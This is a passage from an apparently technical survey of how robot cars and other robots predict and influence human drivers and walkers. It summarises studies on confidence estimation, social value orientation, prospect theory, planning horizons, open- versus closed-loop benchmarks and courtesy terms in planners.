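In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let the robot detect when its model no longer predicts the person well. Like the grocery-store robot described earlier, theirs keeps probabilities for several values of the coefficient $\beta$ and leaves the person more room when surprising actions make low values more probable. They interpret $\beta$ as the planner's confidence in its model instead of the person's rationality. The robot gradually gives old observations less weight, so it can regain confidence.

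The first table of rewards shows how this combines with learning the driver's type. The planner's confidence in its model falls only when no driver type on its list explains the human's action. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, and the list contains only the patient driver. If the robot car moves over and the human holds speed, the probability that $\beta$ is 0.1 rises from 50 to 98 percent, so the planner largely stops relying on its model. If the list also includes the hurried driver, and the two types start out equally likely, the same action raises the probability of the hurried driver to 85 percent and leaves the two values of $\beta$ about equally likely.

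Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive planner with one whose confidence in its model of people was fixed high ($\beta = 10$) and one whose confidence was fixed low ($\beta = 0.05$). When people walked straight to a goal included in the model, all three planners did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive planner kept the drone farther from them and got it to its goal sooner.

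In the last test, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which wasn't among the goals in the model. The three planners kept similar distances from the people, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster than the other two. It could fly efficiently while the model worked and become careful when the model failed.

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the planner assumed that they wouldn't. That assumption is reasonable for a small drone that is supposed to keep out of people's way. But in a merge, the car needs to predict how the driver will react to it, and if it loses confidence in its predictions near the end of its lane, it may not have room to give the driver more space.

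### How much a driver cares about others

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, replace the list of types with a single number, the driver's social value orientation. Psychologists use this measure for how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle $\varphi$ that combines both drivers' rewards into what the human tries to maximize:

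$$g_H = \cos(\varphi)\, r_H + \sin(\varphi)\, r_R$$

An egoistic driver, at 0 degrees, cares only about their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45 degrees, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic one, at 90 degrees, cares only about the other driver's. A competitive driver, at −45 degrees, wants to do better than the other driver. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people were prosocial and about 40 percent were egoistic.

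In the first table of rewards, the hurried driver gains 3 by holding speed against a merging car, but this lowers the robot's reward by 30. Easing off becomes the better choice when $30 \sin\varphi > 3\cos\varphi$, which holds at angles above about 6 degrees, so even slight consideration changes the hurried driver's choice. At −45 degrees, the patient driver would hold speed. A car that sees a driver ease off therefore can't tell a patient egoist from a hurried but considerate driver, though it doesn't need to distinguish them to predict this one choice.

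To estimate the angle, the planner solves the game between the cars for each of several candidate angles, which gives a predicted path for the driver. It then raises the probability of angles whose predicted paths are close to the observed one. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, using rewards learned from the same collection of recordings.

| Prediction method | Error in predicted position |
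|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles that keep their lane | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

Treating driving as a game among egoistic drivers reduced the error by only about 5 percent. Most of the improvement came from estimating how much each driver cared about the other. Updating the angle also worked better than keeping it at the best fixed value, which suggests that drivers' apparent preferences change within a single merge. In one recording, a driver looked egoistic when he or she left too small a gap, prosocial after dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged.

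A personality trait shouldn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle must partly describe the situation. The situation may also explain why merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them (p < 0.002), since a driver who needs to change lanes has more reason to push. The angle can still be useful for prediction, but a car shouldn't assume that a driver who looked competitive at the on-ramp will be competitive a mile later.

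In a simulated merge, the car's estimate of the other driver was vague and inaccurate until the car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. The estimate then quickly became accurate, but that may leave little time to use it, which is a good reason to start probing earlier.

### Drivers who change their minds

Most of these planners, including the one in *When to Probe and When to Act*, assume that the driver's type stays the same during an encounter. This can make a planner slow to notice a change. In the merging example, after the driver slows at three observations in a row, the probability that the driver is the yielding type rises from 30 to 95 percent. If the driver then decides to hold speed, the car needs four observations without slowing before that probability falls below 43 percent, the threshold below which the car should drop behind. If the planner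 instead allows a 10 percent chance that the type switches before each observation, the car needs only two.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) models why a driver might switch roles. In its game, a leader expects the other driver to yield, while a follower prepares for the worst the other driver might do. The human watches the robot car and tends toward the opposite role, so a human leader who concludes that the car is also a leader may become a follower. The robot car plans five seconds ahead and predicts that the human will keep their role at first, then may switch in response to the car's actions. The car can therefore act like a leader early on to bring about the switch.

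The researchers simulated an intersection where whoever arrived first had the right of way, with 1,000 runs for each setting. In these runs, the human started as the leader:

| Robot car's planner | Human's willingness to switch | Car's estimate of it | Car arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't plan for a switch | 1.00 | none | 0% |
| Plans for a switch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Plans for a switch | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
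| Plans for a switch | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Plans for a switch | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

Overestimating the human's willingness made little difference, and no run ended in a collision. Underestimating it slightly made the car give up completely. He and colleagues trace this to the safety rule, which allowed at most a 2 percent chance of getting too close. If the planner puts the chance that the human won't switch at 5 percent, going first would break that limit. The simulated human followed the role model exactly, so the results don't show how often real drivers would switch.

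People can also change between encounters as they learn what a robot does. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory-of-mind model that includes the person's beliefs about the robot. The model assumes that people predict their own path and the robot's by solving a game, based on what they believe about each one's top speed and preferred distance. The robot solves the same game using its estimate of those beliefs. It then compares the two predicted paths with the actual ones and corrects its estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time.

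In a simulation, a robot and a person had to get through a narrow doorway 15 times, while the person's behavior changed from conservative to cooperative to aggressive. A robot that used a common fixed model of walkers collided with the person in 7 of the 15. A robot that used the adaptive model correctly predicted when the person would go first and waited, and it also reached its goal faster.

Liao and colleagues then had 10 people each walk through a real doorway with the robot 20 times, and there were no collisions. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot became faster during periods when people were consistent, but the study had no comparison robot, so the participants' own learning may explain some of the gain. A car rarely meets the same driver 20 times, but drivers in a city with many robot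 cars could learn what to expect from them as a group. A model fitted before the drivers learned this would gradually go out of date.

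## Does a more accurate model always give a better plan?

A more accurate model of the human improves the plan only if it changes what the robot does. Even then, the new plan can be worse, because the planner may look only a short way ahead or run out of time to finish its calculation.

### What accuracy is worth

In the merging example with two decision times left, waiting once before dropping behind earns $4 + 4p$ on average, which beats the 6 for dropping behind at once only when $p$ is above 0.5. A planner that puts $p$ at 0.3 when it is really 0.1 drops behind, as it should, so its error costs nothing. A planner that puts $p$ at 0.55 when it is really 0.45 waits when it shouldn't, and earns 5.8 instead of 6. As long as the estimate and the true $p$ are both below 0.8, the average loss is

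$$|4p - 2|$$

if they lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and zero if they lie on the same side.

An error of 0.2 therefore causes no loss in one case, while a smaller error of 0.1 causes some loss in the other. An engineer who ranked these two models by their average error would pick the worse one. Errors that cross the threshold can also cause large losses. For example, with an estimate of 0.55 and a true $p$ of 0.1, the car loses 1.6.

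### Learning to merge in front

In their 2019 paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz, Dragan and colleagues compared several ways for a robot car to learn about a human driver. In the 2020 revision, the robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The human is behind, in the middle or left lane. The robot car does best by moving left in front of the human, who then slows down to make room. If it lets the human pass first, it loses a lot of forward progress.

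The human was a program that followed the best-response model exactly. It planned five steps ahead, with a reward for making progress, staying in its lane and keeping away from other cars. The theory-of-mind learner was built on the same assumptions and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate only the weights in that reward. The black-box learner trained a neural network to predict the human's plan from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, without assuming that the human has goals. Both started with recordings of the human driving alone. A model-free learner had no model of the human and adjusted its driving by trial and error.

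| Learner | Source of further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind | robot car driving past at constant speed | merged in front from the start, then improved |
| Black-box | robot car driving past at constant speed | never learned to merge in front |
| Black-box | its own driving, with regular retraining | never learned to merge in front |
| Black-box | its own driving plus examples of the best plan | matched the theory-of-mind reward with about ten times the data |
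| Model-free | its own driving | far lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

According to the results caption, the black-box learner in the fourth row still let the human pass first on average, so it probably didn't merge in front as reliably as the theory-of-mind learner. The last row isn't a fair comparison because, as Rohin Shah notes in Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, the other learners knew exactly how the cars would move for any given actions, while the model-free learner had to learn this.

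### Why the black-box learner stayed behind

Before they had any data on interaction, the theory-of-mind and black-box models made very similar predictions, but those predictions changed differently when the robot's plan changed. The black-box model was trained only on a human alone on the road, so its predictions hardly depended on the robot car. This makes the influence term in Sadigh's gradient almost zero, and the car plans as if the human were a moving obstacle. The theory-of-mind model had a term for keeping away from other cars, so it predicted that the human would slow down for a merging car, even though its training data included no examples of this.

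With the black-box model, the car predicted that the human would not react to it, so it cautiously let the human pass. It therefore collected only examples of humans passing, and the additional data did not correct the model as it should have.

A learner can get stuck on its first estimate of how drivers react when it edges toward the lane line. If it estimates that they don't react, it drops behind every time and never edges. After a thousand encounters it still has no example of a driver reacting, so its estimate hasn't changed, even though edging would have earned a higher reward with drivers who do react.

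The theory-of-mind learner could have failed in the same way. Swamy and colleagues point out that with different starting weights and no examples of influence in its data, it would have looked no better than the black-box learners. They suggest adding recordings of people merging in front of each other, which would contain the reactions that a cautious robot car never provokes.

### Humans who break the model's assumptions

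The researchers then changed the simulated human in eight ways, so that the theory-of-mind model was wrong.

| Simulated human | How it differs from the model |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | can't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | swerves away as soon as the robot car angles toward its lane |
| Myopic | plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | minds cars alongside less than cars in its own lane |
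| Bounded controls | has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | has bounded controls and stops if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | wants to be just in front of the robot car |

The theory-of-mind learner still earned more at first with all of these humans. The black-box learner, which now had examples of the best plan where possible, caught up in most cases but never overtook it. This result surprised the researchers, who traced it to the planner.

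With the aggressive human, the theory-of-mind model predicted that the human would slow down more than they did. The planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the wrong prediction made merging in front seem worthwhile within those steps. Merging was actually worthwhile only over the whole drive, so the error improved the plan. The planner earned less reward with the black-box model, and more data didn't help.

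A planner that looks too few steps ahead can do better with a wrong model of the human, because the two errors can cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that squeezing in front of the aggressive human loses 7 points at once and then gains 1 point per step for ten steps, for a total of 3, while staying behind earns 0. With an accurate model and a five-step horizon, the planner computes $5 - 7 = -2$ and stays behind. If a wrong model puts the initial loss at 4, the same planner computes $5 - 4 = 1$, merges, and earns 3. This is luck, because if the true initial loss were 12, the planner with the wrong model would still merge and would lose 2 points overall. With an accurate model and a ten-step horizon, the planner chooses correctly in both cases.

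The researchers also tested models trained on the original human with the changed humans, without retraining. The theory-of-mind model generally did better than the black-box model. With the slower humans (myopic, bounded and panicking), it scored even higher than with the original, because merging in front of a slow driver is easy. The black-box model predicted these drivers poorly because its training data included no driving like theirs.

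The abstract of the paper's 2019 version, as quoted in the Alignment Newsletter, gave a different conclusion, that with enough interaction data "black box approaches eventually dominate". In an earlier task, the robot car came up behind the human to get them to move over. Swamy and colleagues later realized that most wrong predictions still led to the right plan in that task, because nearly all of them had the human leaving the lane. They designed the truck scene so that predicting influence would matter. Which method does better therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box models to do better on average with enough of the right data.

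They also caution that they tested only one road scene and one kind of theory-of-mind model, that the humans were hypothetical, and that in another task the model's errors might combine badly with a short horizon rather than well, as they did here. The choice of humans may also have helped the theory-of-mind learner, because most of the eight still planned by maximizing a reward much like the one it assumed. Wrong models can do harm in other tasks, as in Overcooked, where a planner with a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops.

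### Choices under risk

The researchers based the eight humans on guesses about how people might differ from the model. Psychologists and economists have measured one such difference in detail, which is how people choose when the outcome is uncertain.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points. A more efficient tower earns 105 but collapses 80 percent of the time, so it is worth 21 on average. The noisily rational rule always gives the option with the higher expected reward, here the efficient one, at least a 50 percent chance. It therefore can't predict that most people will choose the stable tower, whatever the value of its rationality coefficient $\beta$. In the lab, people chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials.

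Kwon and colleagues replaced the rule with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics that changes both the rewards and the probabilities before combining them. Gains and losses become

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\eta} & R < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the differences between large amounts. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. A probability $p$ becomes

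$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

which makes small probabilities count for more than they should. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a 5 percent chance counts as about 13 percent.

For the towers, changing the rewards is enough. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and unchanged probabilities, the stable tower is worth $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ and the risky one $0.2 \times \sqrt{105} \approx 2.0$. If these values go into the noisily rational rule with $\beta = 0.5$, the model predicts the stable tower 77 percent of the time. (These parameters are only an illustration.)

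The researchers also asked 30 people online what they would do at a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people said they would stop whether the light had a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of turning red, although driving on was the better choice at 5 percent. A robot car waiting to turn left needs to predict whether the other driver will stop. The researchers measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3 (p < 0.001). The two models did about equally well at 95 percent, so the whole difference came from the 5 percent case.

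A separate online survey of 50 people about the towers gave a larger gap, −8.7 against −1.3. The researchers scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favors the model with more parameters. Their lab test is better evidence because it measured what the robot achieved. Ten people each built a tower with both versions of the robot. The noisily rational robot often reached for the cup the person wanted, then had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm traveled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both).

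The expected rewards of the two towers differed by only one point, and a small bias is most likely to change the choice when the options are that close. When the researchers made one option at the light clearly better, people picked it 93 percent of the time, so a risk-aware model would add little. The main studies covered single decisions, and the robot knew all the rewards and probabilities. At a real intersection, it would have to estimate how likely the other driver thinks a red light is.

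Later work on driving has mostly kept the assumption that drivers choose noisily and tried to measure that noise better. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which both drivers choose noisily and take each other's noise into account. A neural network learns drivers' degree of rationality in different situations from recorded traffic. In simulation, this model was more realistic and efficient than one that assumed a Nash equilibrium between perfectly rational drivers.

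### Paying for accuracy with computing time

A car that spends longer on each plan reacts later or has less computing power for other work. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, which measured the fourfold planning time of the best-response model, describes a car that uses this model only when the benefit is likely to justify the extra computation.

The car has three human models. In the cheapest, the human keeps their speed and heading. In the next, the human pursues their own reward but expects the robot car to keep its speed, and planning takes about twice as long. The best-response model is the most expensive. If planning with model $M$ takes time $T(M)$, the car tries to maximize

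$$r_R - \lambda\, T(M)$$

at each step, where $\lambda$ is the price of computing time. Suppose planning takes 1 unit of time with the cheapest model and 4 with the best one, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The car should then switch up only if the best model would add more than 0.3 to its reward at that step.

Planning with every model to find out whether a more accurate one would help would use up the computation the car is trying to save. Instead, the car estimates how a small change to its current plan would affect the human and the reward. When it considers switching to a more accurate model, it uses what the human has just done instead of computing that model's prediction. It can switch straight to the most accurate model in an emergency, but it moves back to less accurate ones only one model at a time.

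The researchers ran three simulated scenes with 30 starting positions each. In one, cones narrow the road and one car has to yield. The model that needs the least computation often wrongly predicted which car would go first. A robot car that switched between that model and the next least demanding one got close to the reward of a car that always used the better of the two. In another scene, the robot car has to merge into a gap that is too small unless the human makes room, and only the best-response model predicts that they will. The switching car used that model for the merge and one that needs less computation afterward.

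In the last scene, the human wants to enter the robot car's lane, and the robot car has to move forward or back to make space. The method was weaker here because the reward for making space comes several steps later, while the switching rule looks only one step ahead, so the car tended to switch too late. The researchers had to lower $\lambda$ to between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.4 to 5 in the scene with the cones. An engineer would have to choose one value before knowing which scene comes next, and a high value saves computing time but risks a late reaction.

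Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much slow predictions affect driving. They tested different prediction methods with the same planner in a simulator with dense traffic, using 50 scenes per method. The simulator ran either in real time or slowed down to give the planner 10 or 30 times as long to compute. The driving score combines safety, speed and comfort, and higher is better.

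| Prediction method | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a network that also uses the map | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Most similar recorded paths | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

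In real time, the two simplest methods did much better than the others. The neural networks did nearly as well when they had more time, so their slowness explains much of their disadvantage. Faster computers since 2023 should shrink this disadvantage, but a planner that has to test thousands of candidate plans will still need fast predictions.

### Accurate on recordings, worse on the road

Researchers usually measure a prediction method's accuracy on recorded traffic. This is an open-loop test, because the method's predictions can't change what the recorded drivers did. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car and its actions affect what happens next.

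Tran and colleagues found no significant relationship between a prediction method's error on recorded data and how well the car drove when using it. With the more sophisticated of their two planners, the car even tended to drive slightly better with methods that had larger errors. The relationship became strong when they measured each method's error while the car was driving with it. The predictions affect how the car drives, which changes how other drivers behave, and the method then has to predict that changed behavior.

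This feedback accounts for an estimated 77 percent of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70 percent with the other. These estimates are rough because they come from changes in a correlation across only eight methods. The contributions of the different causes also add up to more than 100 percent. With the simpler planner, allowing for several possible futures accounted for 70 percent as well.

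*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer prediction networks with two planners in 50 real traffic scenes that required interaction. The simpler planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several possible paths but starts with the same moves for all of them so that it can decide later. The table gives each network's average error on recordings, counting only the best of its six guesses, and the resulting driving scores out of 1.

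| Prediction method | Error | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, 86 percent smaller | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Extrapolation from current movement | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Perfect predictions gave the best score with both planners, so accuracy has some value. But the most accurate network in the table didn't lead to the best driving, and with the simple planner, extrapolating everyone's movement worked as well as a large network. The contingency planner gained more from good predictions because it could use more of the information in them. Changing the planner helped more than perfecting the predictions. Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner collided in 12 percent of scenes, against 2 percent for the contingency planner.

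With 50 scenes, a 2-percentage-point difference in collision rate is a single crash, so the ranking of the networks could easily change in a larger test. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the simple planner drove jerkily when predictions jumped from one moment to the next, although Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance. The other road users in the 2025 test followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the study measured the value of accurate forecasts for a car that can't influence anyone.

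In other benchmarks, open-loop scores instead measure how closely a planner's path for its own car matches the path a human driver took. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared these scores with driving performance on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A simple car-following rule from over twenty years earlier scored 38 out of 100 in the open-loop test and 77 when it drove among reactive cars. A small network that received only its own car's movement and the center of its lane, and nothing about other road users, had the highest open-loop score, 86, but scored 54 when it drove. Its small errors added up until the car left the road.

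We can learn little from these scores about models of other people, but the researchers also tested one directly. Their best planner tried 15 possible paths and assumed that everyone else would keep their speed and heading. When the researchers removed these crude forecasts, which took almost no computing time, the planner's driving score fell from 92 to 86.

More recent open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Distance from the human's path had only a weak and non-significant rank correlation with closed-loop performance (−0.36, seven planners), while a newer score based on collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 (eight planners). The main exception was SafeDrive, a very cautious planner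 that ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop test, where it lost points for driving too slowly. The paper also cites a finding from Waymo that the two kinds of test agree well for larger and smaller versions of the same design, but not for different designs.

This kind of caution doesn't show up in replays because the recording already fixes how far the car gets, as *WorkIng* (2026) notes for a benchmark of highway work zones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

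### Simulated drivers need to be accurate too

A closed-loop test also uses a model of human driving to control the other cars. In nuPlan's reactive mode, these cars follow the same kind of rule as the planner that scored 77. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this may give that planner an unfair advantage. Dauner and colleagues add that these cars stay in the middle of their lanes and behave too passively.

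Part of the 2023 result is now out of date. Dauner and colleagues found that rule-based planners beat all the learned ones they tested. *CaRL* (2025) presents a purely learned planner that scored slightly higher than their rule-based planner both in reactive traffic (93.12) and among replayed cars (93.87).

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-following cars with cars that had learned from human driving data and could swerve around an obstacle or cut in. On difficult scenes, the score of the rule-based planner from Dauner and colleagues fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of a learned planner, PlanTF, rose from 60.34 to 73.41, overtaking it. The human driver's recorded path, replayed in each scene, scored 68.80 among the rule-following cars and 85.85 among the learned ones, which suggests that the learned cars behave more like the drivers that person had met.

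## Who pays when the car plans around other drivers' reactions?

The other driver often loses time and comfort. The robot's reward doesn't include these losses unless an engineer adds them, so a planner that predicts the other driver will brake can rely on that braking without lowering its own reward. Sun and colleagues note that newer game-theoretic planners cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first.

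Whether the human loses when the robot car merges depends on what would have happened otherwise. For the patient driver in the first table of rewards, if the robot car drops behind while the human eases off, the robot gets 1 and the human gets 3. If the robot merges confidently and the human makes room, they get 10 and 6, so both gain. But if the robot would otherwise have dropped behind while the human held speed, they would have received 4 and 8. Compared with that outcome, the merge gives the robot 6 more and the human 2 less. If the human doesn't react as predicted and holds speed against the merging car, they get −20 and −5, and both lose.

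### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun and colleagues give the planner a reason to care about the human's loss. They write their method in costs, but in terms of rewards the planner maximizes

$$R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H) - \lambda_c \max\big\{0,\; R_H^{\text{alt}} - R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)\big\}.$$

Here $R_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the highest reward the human could have obtained in some alternative situation, and the weight $\lambda_c$ sets how heavily the car's objective penalizes leaving them worse off than that. At $\lambda_c = 0$, the car optimizes only its own reward. The planner still uses the best-response model to predict the human.

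The maximum with zero penalizes the car for making the human worse off but doesn't reward it for making them better off. Sun and colleagues argue that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, as in the prospect theory described earlier. They also considered adding the human's whole cost to the car's, but that would penalize the car for trouble it didn't cause and could make it too cautious.

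The harder choice is the alternative. Sun and colleagues try three:

| What the robot car does in the alternative | Best reward for the human, $R_H^{\text{alt}}$ |
|---|---|
| isn't on the road | $\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_H)$ |
| does whatever helps the human most | $\max_{u_H,\, u_R} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$ |
| carries on as it was | $\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R^{t-1}, u_H)$ |

The second row reverses the shared-goal assumption, so the robot takes on the human's goal. The third gives some weight to the robot car's passengers, who also want to get somewhere, and does not count any inconvenience the car is already causing against it.

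With the patient driver, a maximally helpful robot car would drop behind, so $R_H^{\text{alt}} = 8$. Merging leaves the driver with 6, which is 2 less, so the planner now values merging at $10 - 2\lambda_c$. Dropping behind is still worth 4 to the planner, so the car gives way once $\lambda_c$ is above 3.

Sun and colleagues tested the courtesy term in a one-tenth-scale simulation. In the first lane change, both cars started at 0.85 meters per second. The selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As the courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep their speed. When both cars started at 0.9 meters per second, the courteous car merged behind the human instead. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left across the human's path and made them brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the human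 had passed.

In these scenes, all three alternatives led to the same result, because in each the human would have driven on undisturbed. The results differed when the human wanted to turn right and the robot car was coming straight on from the left. If the alternative was an absent or helpful robot car, going first would have left the human too much worse off, so the robot car slowed down. If the alternative was a robot car that carried on as before, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the robot car went first. An engineer who picks the alternative therefore partly decides who has priority.

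In the oddest result, a robot car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. With a high courtesy weight and another car behind it, the robot car backed up to block that car until the oncoming human had passed. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming human, so it didn't count the inconvenience to the driver behind. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on a real road, and that it's difficult to be courteous to everyone.

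### Are people courteous when they change lanes?

Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term, using 153 recorded lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 in California. They fit two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes with inverse reinforcement learning. The first covered speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the second added courtesy. They then planned the remaining 53 lane changes with each cost function.

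The paths planned with courtesy were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind. This is consistent with courtesy, but there are other possible explanations. Adding the courtesy term also cut the weight on speed from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration from 580 to 67,000, both relative to the weight on reaching the target lane. The smoother merges may therefore come partly from a stronger preference for comfort. A driver may also leave room behind to avoid being hit, a motive the simple closeness term might not capture well.

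Even if people are courteous, their level of courtesy may not be right for a robot car. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could set the courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ above the human level, particularly when the car is empty.

### What traffic as a whole could gain

A car that never influences anyone can also cause problems for other people. *Confident but incomplete*, a study of drivers at intersections where nobody clearly has priority, notes that overly cautious automated cars can slow traffic, frustrate drivers and in some cases contribute to accidents.

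Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, make a more ambitious case for influence. Automated cars that communicate can follow one another closely, in what engineers call a platoon. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of cars is automated, each car has length $L$, and the gap in front of it is $h$, or only $\bar{h}$ if it is an automated car following another one. With cars in random order, a car has the short gap with probability $\alpha^2$. If all the automated cars form one platoon, nearly every one of them has it. The average road space per car is then

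$$L + \alpha^2 \bar{h} + (1-\alpha^2)h \;\text{ in random order,} \qquad L + \alpha \bar{h} + (1-\alpha)h \;\text{ in a platoon.}$$

If cars are 4 meters long, the gaps are 30 and 11 meters, and half the cars are automated, the average road space per car falls from 29.25 meters to 24.5, so the road holds about 19 percent more cars. Lazar and colleagues prove that the gain is at most a factor of 2 in general and about 20 percent with these distances. In a standard formula, the delay from congestion grows with the fourth power of traffic divided by capacity, so 20 percent more capacity cuts that delay by about half at the same level of traffic.

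To form the platoons, the automated cars first sort themselves into lanes. In lanes meant only for automated cars, they then slow down in front of human drivers so that those drivers move right. Finally, they group together in any lane that is still mixed. On a three-lane road with the same distances, this last step adds at most about 6 percent to the capacity that sorting by lane can achieve, so it may not justify much extra interference with drivers.

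Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 cars on two lanes, using the best-response planner of Sadigh and colleagues. Road capacity was mostly between the values for a random and an ideal ordering of the cars, and was closer to the ideal when fewer cars were automated. The human drivers were programs that maximized a reward, but real drivers stuck behind a car slowing down for no visible reason might brake, honk or pass on the wrong side. Drivers about to leave the highway would also be inconvenienced without benefiting much.

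Traffic can also improve when some people agree to be worse off. Sadigh describes simulations in which some automated cars take longer routes to relieve crowded roads, with prices that could compensate their users. The average delay in the best outcome with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish cars. Comparing the best outcome with the worst probably overstates what a typical city would gain.

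*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies and reports that the vehicles using them could also benefit, especially in heavy traffic. No strategy was best at everything. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy labeled egoism gave better mobility and fairness than the one labeled altruism, but worse safety.

### How people react to assertive and yielding cars

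Unlike a robot car's passengers, who chose to ride in it, the drivers around it never agreed to let a planner manage their speed or lane. Lazar and colleagues themselves write that the planner can "implicitly manipulate" what a human driver does. But human drivers do this to each other all the time, for example when they nudge into a lane without asking. The lack of consent is a stronger objection when the car is rewarded for slowing someone down, as in some of the experiments by Sadigh and colleagues, than when slowing them is a side effect of an ordinary merge.

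Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 50 New York drivers what such encounters feel like. In virtual reality, each driver met an automated car 12 times at an intersection with yield signs. One version always yielded, one never did, and one decided using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyzed how the same people drove and counted who crossed first.

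| Automated car | Car crossed first | Familiarity, out of 10 | Drivers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 95% | 7.4 | most stressful |
| Responds to the driver | 42% | 8.3 | least stressful, most relaxing |
| Always yields | 24% | 7.3 | in between, but made drivers hesitate most |

A planner rewarded only for its own progress would choose never to yield. Of the 34 participants who commented on the car that never yielded, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless, though some liked knowing what it would do. People didn't always like the yielding car either. It crept toward the intersection at a slow, constant speed, and drivers couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One called it "pushy aggressive". A car that clearly stopped might have done better, so the result partly reflects how this car yielded.

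Broaddus and colleagues predicted each driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars, without assuming that the driver maximizes a reward. In one scene where both cars turned left and the automated car went first, drivers braked when the yielding or responsive car was close. They accelerated with the car that never yielded, because it was soon out of the way. A model fitted to people's driving around one kind of automated car may therefore predict the same people badly around another.

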